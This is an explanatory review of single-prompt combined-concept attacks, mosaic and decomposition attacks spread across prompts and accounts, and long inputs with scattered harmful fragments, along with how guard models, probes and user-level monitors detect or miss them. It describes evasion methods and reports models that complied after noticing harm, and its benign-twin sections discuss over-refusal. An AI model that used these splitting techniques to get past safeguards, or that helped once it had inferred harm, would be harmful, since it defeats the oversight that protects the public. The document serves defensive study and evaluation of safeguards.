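# Single-prompt attacks that combine harmful concepts, and how they are detected

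## What a combined-concept prompt is and why safeguards can miss it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in response to a written prompt. Its developers want it to help with nearly all requests, but not with the small share that are harmful. Safeguards are all the measures meant to prevent harmful help, from the model's own training to separate programs that check prompts and responses.

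A combined-concept prompt is a single prompt whose harmful meaning depends on two or more concepts taken together. It is harder to recognise than the many harmful requests that one word or topic gives away. For example, "child" is a harmless concept, and so is "betting" for adults in most countries, but a request for help in getting a child to place bets is harmful. A safeguard that scores each topic separately can find both acceptable and let the request through.

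A combined-concept prompt still contains all the information needed to classify it correctly. This distinguishes it from a mosaic attack, in which someone spreads the pieces over separate, harmless-looking prompts so that no single prompt contains the harm.

### What each safeguard has to go on

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, through several rounds of training on harmful and harmless ones. The model takes the whole conversation as input. Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate, however. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the activations of three open models, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads or writes text. At the last word of the user's instruction, the activations grouped prompts mainly by whether they were harmful. At the end of the input, after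 the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they grouped prompts by whether the model would refuse. At the earlier position, most of the harmful prompts that the models answered were grouped with the harmful prompts they refused, so a model's activations can indicate harm even when it goes on to help.

A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its only input is text, which can be the prompt, the response, or both, depending on the design.

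A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects. The simplest kind, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe as their starting point, computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one position in the text, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is a weighted sum, and it is tempting to conclude that such a probe must score concepts one at a time. That would be a mistake. The things it adds up are activations, and each activation already depends on all the text before it, so that, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the position at the end of the instruction captures information from the entire instruction. If the model has somewhere computed a number that rises only when a child is the one doing the betting,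 a linear probe can use that number. If the model has computed no such thing, or if the probe's training examples gave it no reason to use it, the combination goes unnoticed.

Much the same is true of guard models. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, a study of image generators, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that text filters let harmful combinations pass because they judge each concept in isolation. That is literally true of a keyword list. A guard model processes the full prompt and its design doesn't force it to treat the words separately, but it can learn to rely on individual words or fragments. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models by revealing prompts a tenth at a time, from left to right, and tracking the unsafe score. In guard models that generate their verdict as a next word, the score often jumped abruptly when one suspicious-looking fragment appeared.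 The paper uses this comparison to recommend a rival design, so the result should be treated with some caution, but other work points the same way. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a learned hate-speech classifier caught implicit hate largely through identity terms such as "gay" and "black", and the same terms caused its false alarms.

A detector that relies on single fragments will do badly when no single fragment is suspicious. Another layer of safeguards may not make up for this, judging by the best available evidence, which comes from a neighbouring problem. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests and wrote each at three levels of explicitness, keeping the intent fixed. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 12 of them in their blunt wording and 340 in their indirect wording. Karne then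 set seven monitors to a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that each could wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer, the four guard models missed between 153 and 321, and the three monitors that read activations missed between 259 and 270.

Combining monitors hardly helped. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than independent failures would predict. When a pair had to share the same 1% allowance, flagging every request that either monitor flagged never beat the best single monitor. Karne attributes the overlap to softer wording, which lowers both the model's internal reading of harm and the guard's. The experiment varied the wording but not the number of concepts, so its figures do not measure combined-concept prompts. But those prompts also lack explicit harm words, so the layers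 may well fail together on them too.

### Three forms that are easy to confuse

The purest form, which this account calls compositional harm, combines concepts that are each harmless alone into something harmful. For example, a comic rhyme about a classmate is harmless, and so is one about a pig, but a rhyme that casts the classmate as the pig, for reading aloud at school, is bullying. Zhang and colleagues define this form exactly for images, as a set of concepts that each pass an ideal safety test alone but produce a picture that fails it when a system combines them all. One of their mild examples is a child and an arcade, which together can suggest underage gambling.

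In a divided request, someone cuts a complete harmful request into fragments and places them in one input. For example, in a long file of office notes, one note might name a colleague and another might mention that somebody ought to be humiliated at the party, with a last line that asks for a speech based on the notes. If the fragments were joined, the request would be explicit and most safeguards would handle it correctly, but they are not joined until the model combines them. The classmate's case is different because the prompt already states its request plainly, and the harm lies in what the request means.

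The remaining form involves concepts that are already sensitive, though none sensitive enough to trigger anything. Call it a below-threshold combination. It presupposes a particular set-up, which *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found in all the commercial moderation services it audited: the service returns several scores, one for each sub-category of harm, and customers can set a cut-off and act on it automatically. Suppose that a draft message to a former partner hints at anger, at heavy drinking and at turning up unannounced. The service gives it 0.4 for violence, 0.3 for substance abuse and 0.4 for harassment, and the cut-off is 0.5. Nothing fires. If the three scores were independent probabilities, the chance that at least one category applied would be

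1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.748

which is well over the cut-off. Categories of harm are seldom independent, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, but the rule "act if any one score passes 0.5" throws the joint information away whatever the figure is.

How often this happens in practice is unknown, and no published experiment appears to test it directly. Such an experiment would need prompts whose category scores all fall below the cut-off, human judgements that each prompt as a whole is harmful, and a count of how many get through. The nearest evidence is in *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), which describes a guard that links its category scores by logical rules. In the one example illustrated, the linking raises the probability that an input is unsafe from 0.48 to 0.63, across a cut-off of 0.5. This shows that the effect can occur, but not how often. Their method also has a version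 of the same weakness. When Kang and Li trained the rule weights on simulated scores, they labelled a case unsafe only if at least one category exceeded 0.5, so a case with five categories at 0.45 counted as safe.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models find every violation in a text that contains several. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels and is therefore dominated by common ones such as insults, but only 0.54 on macro-F1, which counts every category equally. Models evidently overlook the rarer violations. But the benchmark is less relevant to combined-concept prompts than it sounds, because each violation in it is a violation by itself. A moderator that catches the insult and misses the reference to drugs has still flagged the text.

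The literature has no agreed terms for these patterns. Zhang and colleagues call combined concepts "multi-concept compositional unsafety". *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) treats the same pattern in sets of images as a kind of implicit toxicity. For divided requests, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) uses "compositional reasoning attacks", while Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use "reconstruction attacks". "Compositional" can therefore refer to either combined concepts or divided requests, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. For example, a guard that could rejoin the fragments of a divided request might then be able to assess it by ordinary means, but rejoining does not help with the classmate and the pig.

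Combining concepts also differs from stacking evasion techniques, which means applying several disguises to one request. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, examined attacks that both fragment the request and have the answer come back in coded language. Restating a disguised request in plain, complete sentences exposes a request of a familiar kind, but restating a combined-concept prompt this way changes nothing because it was already in plain sentences. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding jailbreaks (prompts engineered to get around safety training) and altered spellings from their study, so that they measure the effect of ordinary requests. A divided request falls somewhere between, since splitting it is itself a sort of disguise.

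### What an additive score can and cannot do

A safeguard that checks concepts one by one can sometimes catch a harmful combination, although people often say it can't. Simple arithmetic shows where its limit lies.

An additive score is a harm score that sums one contribution per concept, whatever else is present. Write x = 1 if a concept occurs in the prompt and x = 0 if it does not. For two concepts A and B with weights a and b, the score is

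S = a·x(A) + b·x(B)

and the safeguard flags the prompt when S exceeds a threshold t. Let both weights be 1 and let t be 1.5. A prompt with A alone scores 1 and passes. So does a prompt with B alone. A prompt with both scores 2, and the safeguard flags it. The pair fires and its members do not, which is exactly the behaviour one wants for child and betting.

How can a sum do this? The notion of an interaction makes it clearer. An interaction is the part of a combination's effect that the separate effects of its members do not account for. For a pair, with f standing for whatever quantity is of interest, it is

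I(A,B) = f(A and B) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither)

For the score just described, I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as it is for any additive score. For the verdict, counting a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The threshold therefore adds an interaction that the score lacks, which is enough to detect a single harmful pair.

It is not enough when a safeguard must handle certain sets of four concepts. One such set is child (A), betting (B), driving (C) and whisky (D), with weights a, b, c and d.

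| Concepts in the prompt | Typical meaning | Right verdict | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| child, betting | helping a child to gamble | harmful | a + b > t |
| driving, whisky | driving after drinking | harmful | c + d > t |
| child, driving | the school run | harmless | a + c ≤ t |
| betting, whisky | adults at a casino bar | harmless | b + d ≤ t |

Adding the two conditions for the harmful pairs gives a + b + c + d > 2t, and adding the two for the harmless pairs gives a + b + c + d ≤ 2t. These cannot both hold, whatever the weights and threshold. An additive score must therefore get at least one of the four pairs wrong, no matter how much training data is used.

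The pattern in the table is not rare. Concepts can be drawn as points in a graph, with a line joining each harmful pair. Graph theorists call this a threshold graph if an additive score, with suitable weights and a suitable threshold, can sort all the pairs correctly. They have proved that such a score exists unless some four concepts form the pattern in the table. A small set of concepts may not contain it, but among the hundreds that turn up in real prompts, it is easy to find two unrelated harmful pairs whose concepts are harmless when mixed across the pairs. One such group of four is enough to make an additive score misclassify at least one pair.

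The repair is to give pairs weights of their own. The score

S = x(A)·x(B) + x(C)·x(D)

with a threshold of 0.5 gets the whole table right, because each product equals 1 only if both of its concepts are present. Polynomial probes apply the same idea to a model's internal signals. The price is the number of terms. A vocabulary of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples, and most of them will never occur in any set of training examples, so something other than brute listing has to decide which ones matter.

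The proof covers only scores that add up concepts. For the reasons given earlier, neither a modern guard model nor a linear probe has to work that way, so the proof applies to them only to the extent that they have learned to behave as if they did. The table also makes the pair score look better than it is, because it assigns each pair one meaning. "Child" and "betting" also occur together in a parent's question about gambling advertisements. A product term registers only that both concepts are present, not who does what to whom, or why.

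### Benign twins and the price of false alarms

A benign twin is a harmless prompt that shares most of its concepts with a harmful one. The parent's question, for example, is the benign twin of the request to get a child betting. Twins test whether a detector has learned the harmful relation between concepts or only which words tend to appear together, because a detector that relies on the words alone will flag both prompts. Kang and Li built a test set, TwinSafety, from pairs that differ by a few words but greatly in meaning. One pair contains a question about an illegal drug's chemical formula and properties and a question about where to find the drug.

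If every sensitive word has a weight of 1 and the threshold stays at 1.5, the additive score from above flags any prompt that contains two sensitive words. This very simple safeguard would look excellent on a test set without twins, such as one that contrasts harmful requests with recipes and holiday plans. In use, it would block a chemist asking which two reagents give off a toxic gas and so must not share a shelf, a nurse checking what dose of a sedative becomes an overdose in an elderly patient, and a security analyst asking how password-stealing malware got in. These people routinely use sensitive words together because preventing harm requires talking about it.

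*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) provides measurements relevant to security staff. It tested defences that train a model to disregard malicious instructions planted in the material it works on, using harmless texts that contained trigger words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". One defence, SecAlign, wrongly rejected 3.3 to 6.7% of these texts in general settings and 45 to 65% in security settings. Its training had included harmless security documents to prevent this, but the model seems to have learned an interaction between security topics and trigger words instead of the meaning of the texts. No comparable figures seem to exist for chemists or nurses, so the argument for them rests on how the rule works. Guard models do make errors of the same general type, however. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes many of its own model's false positives to innocent uses of words like "charge" and "punish",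 and to educational questions that mention a sensitive subject.

How much a given false positive rate matters depends on how rare harmful prompts are. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports on a guard that catches 96.7% of the harmful prompts in a test set named WildJailbreak, with a false positive rate of 9.05%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 99.03%. Precision is that high only because harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones in the set by more than nine to one. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, as an illustration of everyday traffic, the same guard would raise about 90 false alarms for each harmful prompt it caught, and its precision would fall to roughly 1%. A catch rate therefore means little without a false positive rate. The false positive rate on benign twins also needs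 separate attention, because the average over ordinary prompts can be tiny even when nearly all the errors affect people in a few professions.

Adding harmless near-misses to a guard's training data can backfire, as Karne found. Training a guard on harmful requests in all three wordings had raised its catch rate, on requests that the model would answer, from 24% to 98%, but also caused more false alarms on harmless text. Adding harmless prompts from a benchmark of wrongly refused requests then erased all the improvement on other test sets, because the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request was harmless. Using harmless requests that contained harm words and were written at the same three levels of explicitness worked better. The catch rate stayed at 89%, and the improvement carried over to new test sets. The harmless examples had to vary in the same way as the harmful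 ones. For combined concepts, this would mean varying the relation between the concepts while keeping the words as similar as possible.

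## Mosaic attacks spread across separate prompts

A mosaic attack splits a harmful request across separate prompts, none of which shows what its piece is for, so even a careful reader can't recognize the attack from any one of them. When a single prompt contains the whole request, a careful enough reader can tell it from a similar benign prompt because the texts differ.

For example, suppose a school forbids pupils to have essays written for them. A pupil asks a chatbot for an outline in one conversation, a background paragraph in another and a closing sentence in a third. Honest pupils make each of these requests every day, and none of the three conversations shows that this pupil will paste the answers together and hand them in.

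### Where the term comes from

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, introduced the name "Mosaic Prompts". Their argument starts from the idea that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and on the structure that joins them. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure. A filter can check every e as it goes past. It cannot check w, because the user requests the pieces in independent contexts and applies S somewhere else, so w never reaches the filter. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov had described much the same loophole in his laws of robotics: several robots each do something that looks innocent, and a person ends up poisoned.

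The formula also shows that the attack only works if the user knows S. In principle anyone can assemble a forbidden text from single letters, which every filter must permit, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. The danger of a mosaic attack therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in getting the pieces and how much in joining them, which Glukhov and colleagues think one can only judge case by case. They concluded that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use security tools such as user monitoring and access control, because better filters alone would not solve it.

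Later papers use "mosaic" more loosely. *Magnet* (2026) treats mosaic prompting as another name for "goal decomposition", and "decomposition attack" is now the more common term. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies "mosaic" to the successive turns of one conversation, in which every turn is safe by itself but the whole transcript is harmful. The narrower sense from 2023 is more useful for thinking about safeguards, because a model normally receives the earlier turns of a conversation but does not receive what the same person asked in a different conversation.

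### Gathering information and forcing an output

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes two kinds of adversary by what counts as success. A security adversary tries to force the model to produce one forbidden output, as in an ordinary jailbreak. An inferential adversary pieces together the forbidden conclusion from many permitted answers.

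Success for a security adversary is all or nothing. The score is 1 if the model's answer belongs to a set of forbidden outputs and 0 if it does not, and anyone can check this by reading the answer. That test is useless for an inferential adversary, since every answer may be permissible. The 2025 paper instead compares what the adversary believes before and after the exchange. For a multiple-choice question, let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct option beforehand and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

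p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because both are ninefold. With natural logarithms, multiplying by p₁ gives the first rise a score of about 0.02 and the second about 1.98, which fits the intuition that only the second adversary has learned something usable.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They kept 744 questions that a guard model flagged when asked directly. Small open models then attacked larger ones, while guard models filtered both questions and answers. Breaking the questions up extracted more information on average than PAIR, an established automated jailbreak, and triggered the filters less often.

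A defence against an inferential adversary has to limit how much each answer reveals, which quickly makes the answers less useful. Suppose a mechanism lets at most ε leak per answer. Under favourable assumptions, roughly that the answers together reveal no more than the sum of what each reveals alone, k answers leak at most kε. A provider that wants a fixed ceiling over 100 queries must then limit each answer to a hundredth of that ceiling. Honest users get equally restricted answers, because the mechanism cannot distinguish them from attackers.

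### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) objects to WMDP as a test of such attacks. Two Claude models answered over 99.9% of its questions without refusing, so an attacker would have no reason to disguise the questions. Breaking the questions up also lowered accuracy. The objection applies less to the 2025 experiment just described, which kept only questions that a guard model flagged. Still, a convincing test needs questions that strong models refuse and weak models cannot answer.

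Their pipeline, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, produces such questions. ("Stateful" means that a defence keeps some memory of earlier queries.) GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful ones, and three filters followed:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the correct option.
- A safety-trained model, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, had to refuse the question.
- Two weaker open models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

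Fifty biology questions remained after filtering, and the researchers added 15 on cybersecurity. The paper gives the initial biology pool as 4,800 questions in one place and 7,500 in another, so roughly 0.7% to 1% of the questions remained. The researchers used agreement between models instead of a verified answer key, so some of the "correct" answers could be wrong.

The attacker in these tests has a weak model without safeguards, which does little better than guess, and access to a strong model that has them. When asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Spreading each question over several innocuous-looking queries raised it to 45.3%, and an improved version of that attack raised it to 50.6%. Jailbreaks did at least as well as mosaic attacks against models that refused less, such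 as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so mosaic attacks matter most for the models that handle single prompts best.

To test detection, Brown and colleagues compared pieces of refused questions with pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, produced in the same way. The comparison is demanding because both sets come from the same fields. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

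| Detector | Without memory | With memory of the user's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

On jailbreak prompts, the same guard model scored 0.71 as released and 0.89 after fine-tuning. The pieces of a mosaic are therefore harder to recognise than jailbreak prompts, even for a detector trained on them.

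The better design for the memory scores every prompt as it arrives and keeps a buffer of up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. A classifier then classifies the user from the contents of this buffer. Showing the classifier only the user's most recent queries worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when harmless queries outnumbered harmful ones and pushed the earlier pieces of the attack out of the window.

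The improvement from 0.71 to 0.86 is substantial, though the two figures rank different things: the first ranks prompts and the second ranks users. The precision figures are more sobering. With each detector set to catch 90% of harmful cases, and one in 1,000 of an attacker's prompts harmful, precision was 0.3% without memory and 13.9% with it. Memory stops dilution from burying the signal, but about six flags in seven are still wrong. (The paper also lists a "false positive rate" for each setting. In every row it equals one minus the precision, so it is not a false positive rate in the usual sense.)

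The buffer also depends on the scores it is meant to improve on, because it selects prompts that look slightly suspicious on their own. If none of the pieces looked suspicious, the selection would be no better than a random sample of the user's history.

Mehta, Selvanayagam and Lam (2026), in *FragBench*, obtained much higher figures by modelling the links between a user's sessions. Their benchmark draws on 24 real cyber-incident campaigns, and their user-level detectors reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and catch rate) of 0.88 to 0.96. A judge that read one prompt at a time performed near chance by design, because the benchmark hardens its fragments against such a judge. The pattern across sessions can therefore be a strong signal when the service knows which sessions belong together.

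### The limit on judging queries one at a time

How well could a detector without memory ever do? Take the extreme case, in which every query in a mosaic attack looks exactly like an honest user's. A detector that receives only the query must then flag attackers and honest users at the same rate. If it flags a share r of such queries, independently each time, the chance that it flags an attacker at least once in k queries is

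1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 0.1% and k = 10, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. An honest user who sends ten such queries has the same chance of being flagged. To catch half of all ten-query attackers, the detector would have to flag 6.7% of these queries, so it would also stop the honest pupil who wants an outline about one time in 15.

A better classifier cannot solve this problem, because it cannot tell two identical inputs apart. Reading the model's activations does not help either, because the same prompt in a fresh conversation produces the same activations whoever typed it.

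La Malfa and colleagues prove a strict version of this trade-off. Suppose that answering a prompt is useful after one history but completes a harmful whole after another. A defender without memory must treat the prompt the same way in both cases. To never complete the harmful whole, it must always refuse, which makes it useless to the honest user. The same is true of a defender that remembers any fixed number of recent prompts, because the prompt that distinguishes the two histories may lie just outside the window. A running summary of the whole history can be enough under their assumptions, although a perfect summary may have to distinguish exponentially many situations. The proof applies to defenders that must never fail, a standard no real provider meets. A provider that tolerates some failures faces the trade-off in the formula above.

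Remembering past queries only helps if the service knows which ones belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, imagine two scenarios in which a service receives exactly the same requests from the same accounts. In one, a single person controls several of the accounts and combines the answers, while in the other, the accounts belong to strangers. Because the service receives the same information in both scenarios, any defence acts the same way in both, even with a complete history and a perfect understanding of every request.

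The test covered 91 tasks and included 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help that the attacks needed. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies tested stopped the attacks while staying within these caps. On families of tasks that were new to the defences, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time at the first attempt and every time by the second. Defences had an advantage in one case, when honest requests came from recognisable, returning users and attacks came from new identities, because a new identity was then a warning sign. This advantage disappeared once attackers could retry and learn from what the service blocked.

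*TwinGate* (2026) tries to avoid the identity problem by comparing each request with earlier ones from all users, and reports large gains over defences with and without memory. Sun and colleagues ran an adapted version under their own protocol. They object that similar requests can come from one person with a plan or from thirty students with the same homework, a problem for any method of this kind.

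These results assume an attacker who can obtain unlimited identities at no cost, so the limit describes an attacker's best case. Real attackers may not be able to do this. Brown and colleagues point out that new accounts require new payment details, and that switching accounts often can itself look odd. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning accounts, although its operators had broken their work into individually plausible requests. In Brown and colleagues' own tests, the pieces could also be partly told apart from honest queries, with an AUC of 0.76 for single prompts.

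This limit does not apply to combined-concept prompts. The text of such a prompt differs from that of its benign twin, so a detector can in principle flag every such prompt and none of the twins. If the detector fails, better training or a better design may fix it. The limit returns when an honest person and a malicious one would type the same words. A nurse and a poisoner could both ask what dose of a sedative is dangerous, and the prompt contains no evidence of who is asking. Even a detector that recognizes combinations of concepts perfectly could not identify the sender's unstated purpose.

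### Conversations and their single-prompt equivalents

A conversation with several turns falls between the two types. It can be a mosaic for a filter that checks each message separately, but a safeguard that reads the whole transcript has all the evidence in one input by the last turn. Glukhov and colleagues classify multi-turn jailbreaks as a security problem for a similar reason. These attacks still aim at a forbidden output, or a forbidden combination of outputs within one context, which a filter on the model's responses could block. Agents that encounter the pieces on different screens are another borderline case.

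If only the location of a request's parts mattered, a model that receives the full conversation should treat a request spread over five turns like the same request in one. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* by writing harmful instructions in both forms with the same meaning. The average difference was small, with single-turn attacks succeeding 21.0% of the time and multi-turn attacks 24.1%.

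The averages hide cases where one format worked much better than the other. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. But on GPT-4, attacks that asked for an answer in Welsh succeeded 58% of the time in one turn and 4% over several. Having all the evidence in one input therefore makes a correct judgement possible but does not guarantee it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks relied on ciphers and less common languages, so the rates are weak evidence about current models or undisguised combinations of harmless concepts.

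Broomfield and colleagues also propose a defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail. A model first restates the whole input as a plain English instruction, and the protected model responds to that restatement. If the protected model refuses, the user gets the refusal; otherwise, the system discards the restatement and answers the original input. The idea is that safety training covers plain English far better than unusual formats, so refusals are most reliable when the request is in plain English.

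They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with two kinds of attack that distribute the text of a request over several images.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

The fall from 44% to 6% is large, and NeMo's similar fall came with far more refusals of harmless inputs. The rise from 13% to 17% is less certain, because it rests on only 90 harmless instructions, each in two formats. The researchers did not test the guardrail on multi-turn conversations. It could plausibly work there if the rewriting model received the full transcript, since that model joins scattered pieces well. It cannot do this for a mosaic attack, because the other pieces are missing from the input. Rewriting also would not expose a combined-concept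 prompt, which is already in plain sentences.

### The two attack types compared

The evidence of a single-prompt attack is all in one prompt, which the service has to process anyway, so checking it for harmful combinations requires no new information about the user. Finding a mosaic attack means keeping and comparing users' histories, because the evidence is spread across prompts. Attackers can also spread those prompts across multiple accounts, and closing that gap would take stronger identity checks, which Sun and colleagues say would reduce both access and privacy.

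| | Combined-concept prompt | Mosaic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the evidence | In one input | Across several prompts, and in how the user combines the answers |
| Memory needed | None beyond the prompt itself | A record of earlier queries, linked to whoever will combine the answers |
| Privacy cost | Low, if the service checks the prompt and keeps no record | High: stored histories, and possibly identity or payment checks |
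| Possible detector | A guard model or probe that responds to how the concepts fit together | A user-level monitor, such as a buffer of each user's most suspicious prompts |

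## Long inputs whose harmful meaning must be inferred

A person can split a request into pieces and scatter them through an input as long as a short novel. This resembles a mosaic attack, except that the model has every piece and must infer the request from them before it can answer. In a study first posted in February 2026, Fu and colleagues tested whether 15 models judge such a request as they would judge the same request in plain words. Most judged the scattered version far less reliably.

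### The same request, whole and in pieces

The researchers took the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and presented each in four forms. The control, which they call direct retrieval, contains the complete request word for word in one place. The other forms contain only pieces of it, which relate to each other in different ways:

- In single-hop aggregation, two pieces complement each other, and the model only has to put them together.
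- In chain reasoning, three pieces depend on one another in sequence.
- In multi-hop deduction, the model has to supply a connecting idea that none of the four pieces names.

Every input ends with the same neutral instruction to combine the information. The pieces appear either alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text from unrelated books. Each of the 100 requests appears in four forms and at three lengths, so each model received 1,200 inputs.

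The outcome measure is the safety ratio, the share of responses judged safe. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for complete fulfilment of the original request, counted as unsafe. Under this lenient threshold, a response with some prohibited content can count as safe, as can a confused answer from a model that never worked out the goal, so a high safety ratio doesn't necessarily mean a high refusal rate. Three judge models gave identical scores to about 96 to 97% of the responses that all of them rated, so the choice of judge matters little, although the judges could share the same errors.

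| Form of the request | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request (control) | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Single-hop aggregation | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain reasoning | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Multi-hop deduction | 52% | 40% | 40% |

These figures are averages over the 15 models. Even without filler, the gap between the control and the three combined forms is 44 percentage points. Filler widens it to 53 points, with nearly all of the increase in the first 16,000 tokens. When Fu and colleagues ran three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests, the combined average kept falling with length, from 81% to 57% to 47%, while the control stayed above 97%.

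The pieces' position in the text (beginning, middle or end) made little difference. Spreading them out instead of placing them next to each other lowered GPT-oss-120b's average safety ratio from 86% to 68%. The ratio for GPT-oss-20b, the other model tested, fell only from 74% to 72%.

The models differ enormously. In the table below, "combined" is the average of the three forms in which the request is in pieces.

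| Model | Combined, no filler | Combined, 64,000 tokens | Control, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 44% | 60% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 75% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 89% | 48% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 58% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 40% | 98% |
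| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 34% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 16% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 6% | 55% |

Most of these models had successors by November 2026, so the averages are a poor guide to what the newest ones do. Newer models also don't always do better. GPT-5.2 is far ahead of GPT-4.1, but Gemini 3 Flash did worse on long inputs than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it was also the only model that often fulfilled the complete request. Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash had higher safety ratios with filler than without. They may have refused more often or lost track of the pieces, since the ratio counts both as safe.

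The gap appears in every category of harm. Averaged over models and lengths, the combined ratio ranges from 32.6% for cybercrime and intrusion to 62.0% for harassment and bullying, while the control stays between 91% and 98%. Cybercrime is unusual in that its ratio was as low with two complementary pieces as with multi-hop deduction (31% for both), whereas the ratio for harassment fell from 70% to 55%. Perhaps pieces of a hacking request look like ordinary technical documentation, but the study did not test this. The categories are also small, with 28 requests on cybercrime, 11 on harassment, and only four on chemical or biological weapons and drugs.

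### Failing to infer, to recognise or to refuse

A model can go wrong with a divided request by failing to work out the goal, by working it out but not recognising it as harmful, or by recognising the harm and helping anyway.

To check for the first failure, Fu and colleagues wrote harmless goals on matching subjects, divided them in the same way and measured how often a model reconstructed them correctly. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed 95 to 100% of them at every length. In multi-hop deduction at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b got every harmless goal right, but its safety ratio on the harmful ones was 40%. Difficulty in joining the pieces therefore does not explain the unsafe responses. The scoring rule also supports this conclusion, because a model can hardly fulfil a request completely without working out what to do.

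At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b handled only 75% of harmless requests correctly when they appeared in full in the text. In the control, where harmful requests also appeared in full, some of its "safe" responses may therefore have occurred because the model missed the request. Even if that were true of a quarter of them, the control's score would still be well above 40%.

None of this shows whether a model recognised the harm. To find out, the researchers sorted GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning on combined inputs of 16,000 tokens. They used three settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before it answers.

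| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not recognised | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

In nearly four in five unsafe responses at low effort, the model's reasoning joined the pieces but never identified the result as harmful. At high effort, the share was a little over half. This breakdown suggests that the failure often occurs between inference and refusal, when the model infers a procedure without identifying its purpose. In a substantial minority of failures, the model notices a problem and helps anyway. The evidence is observational and comes from one model, whose written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

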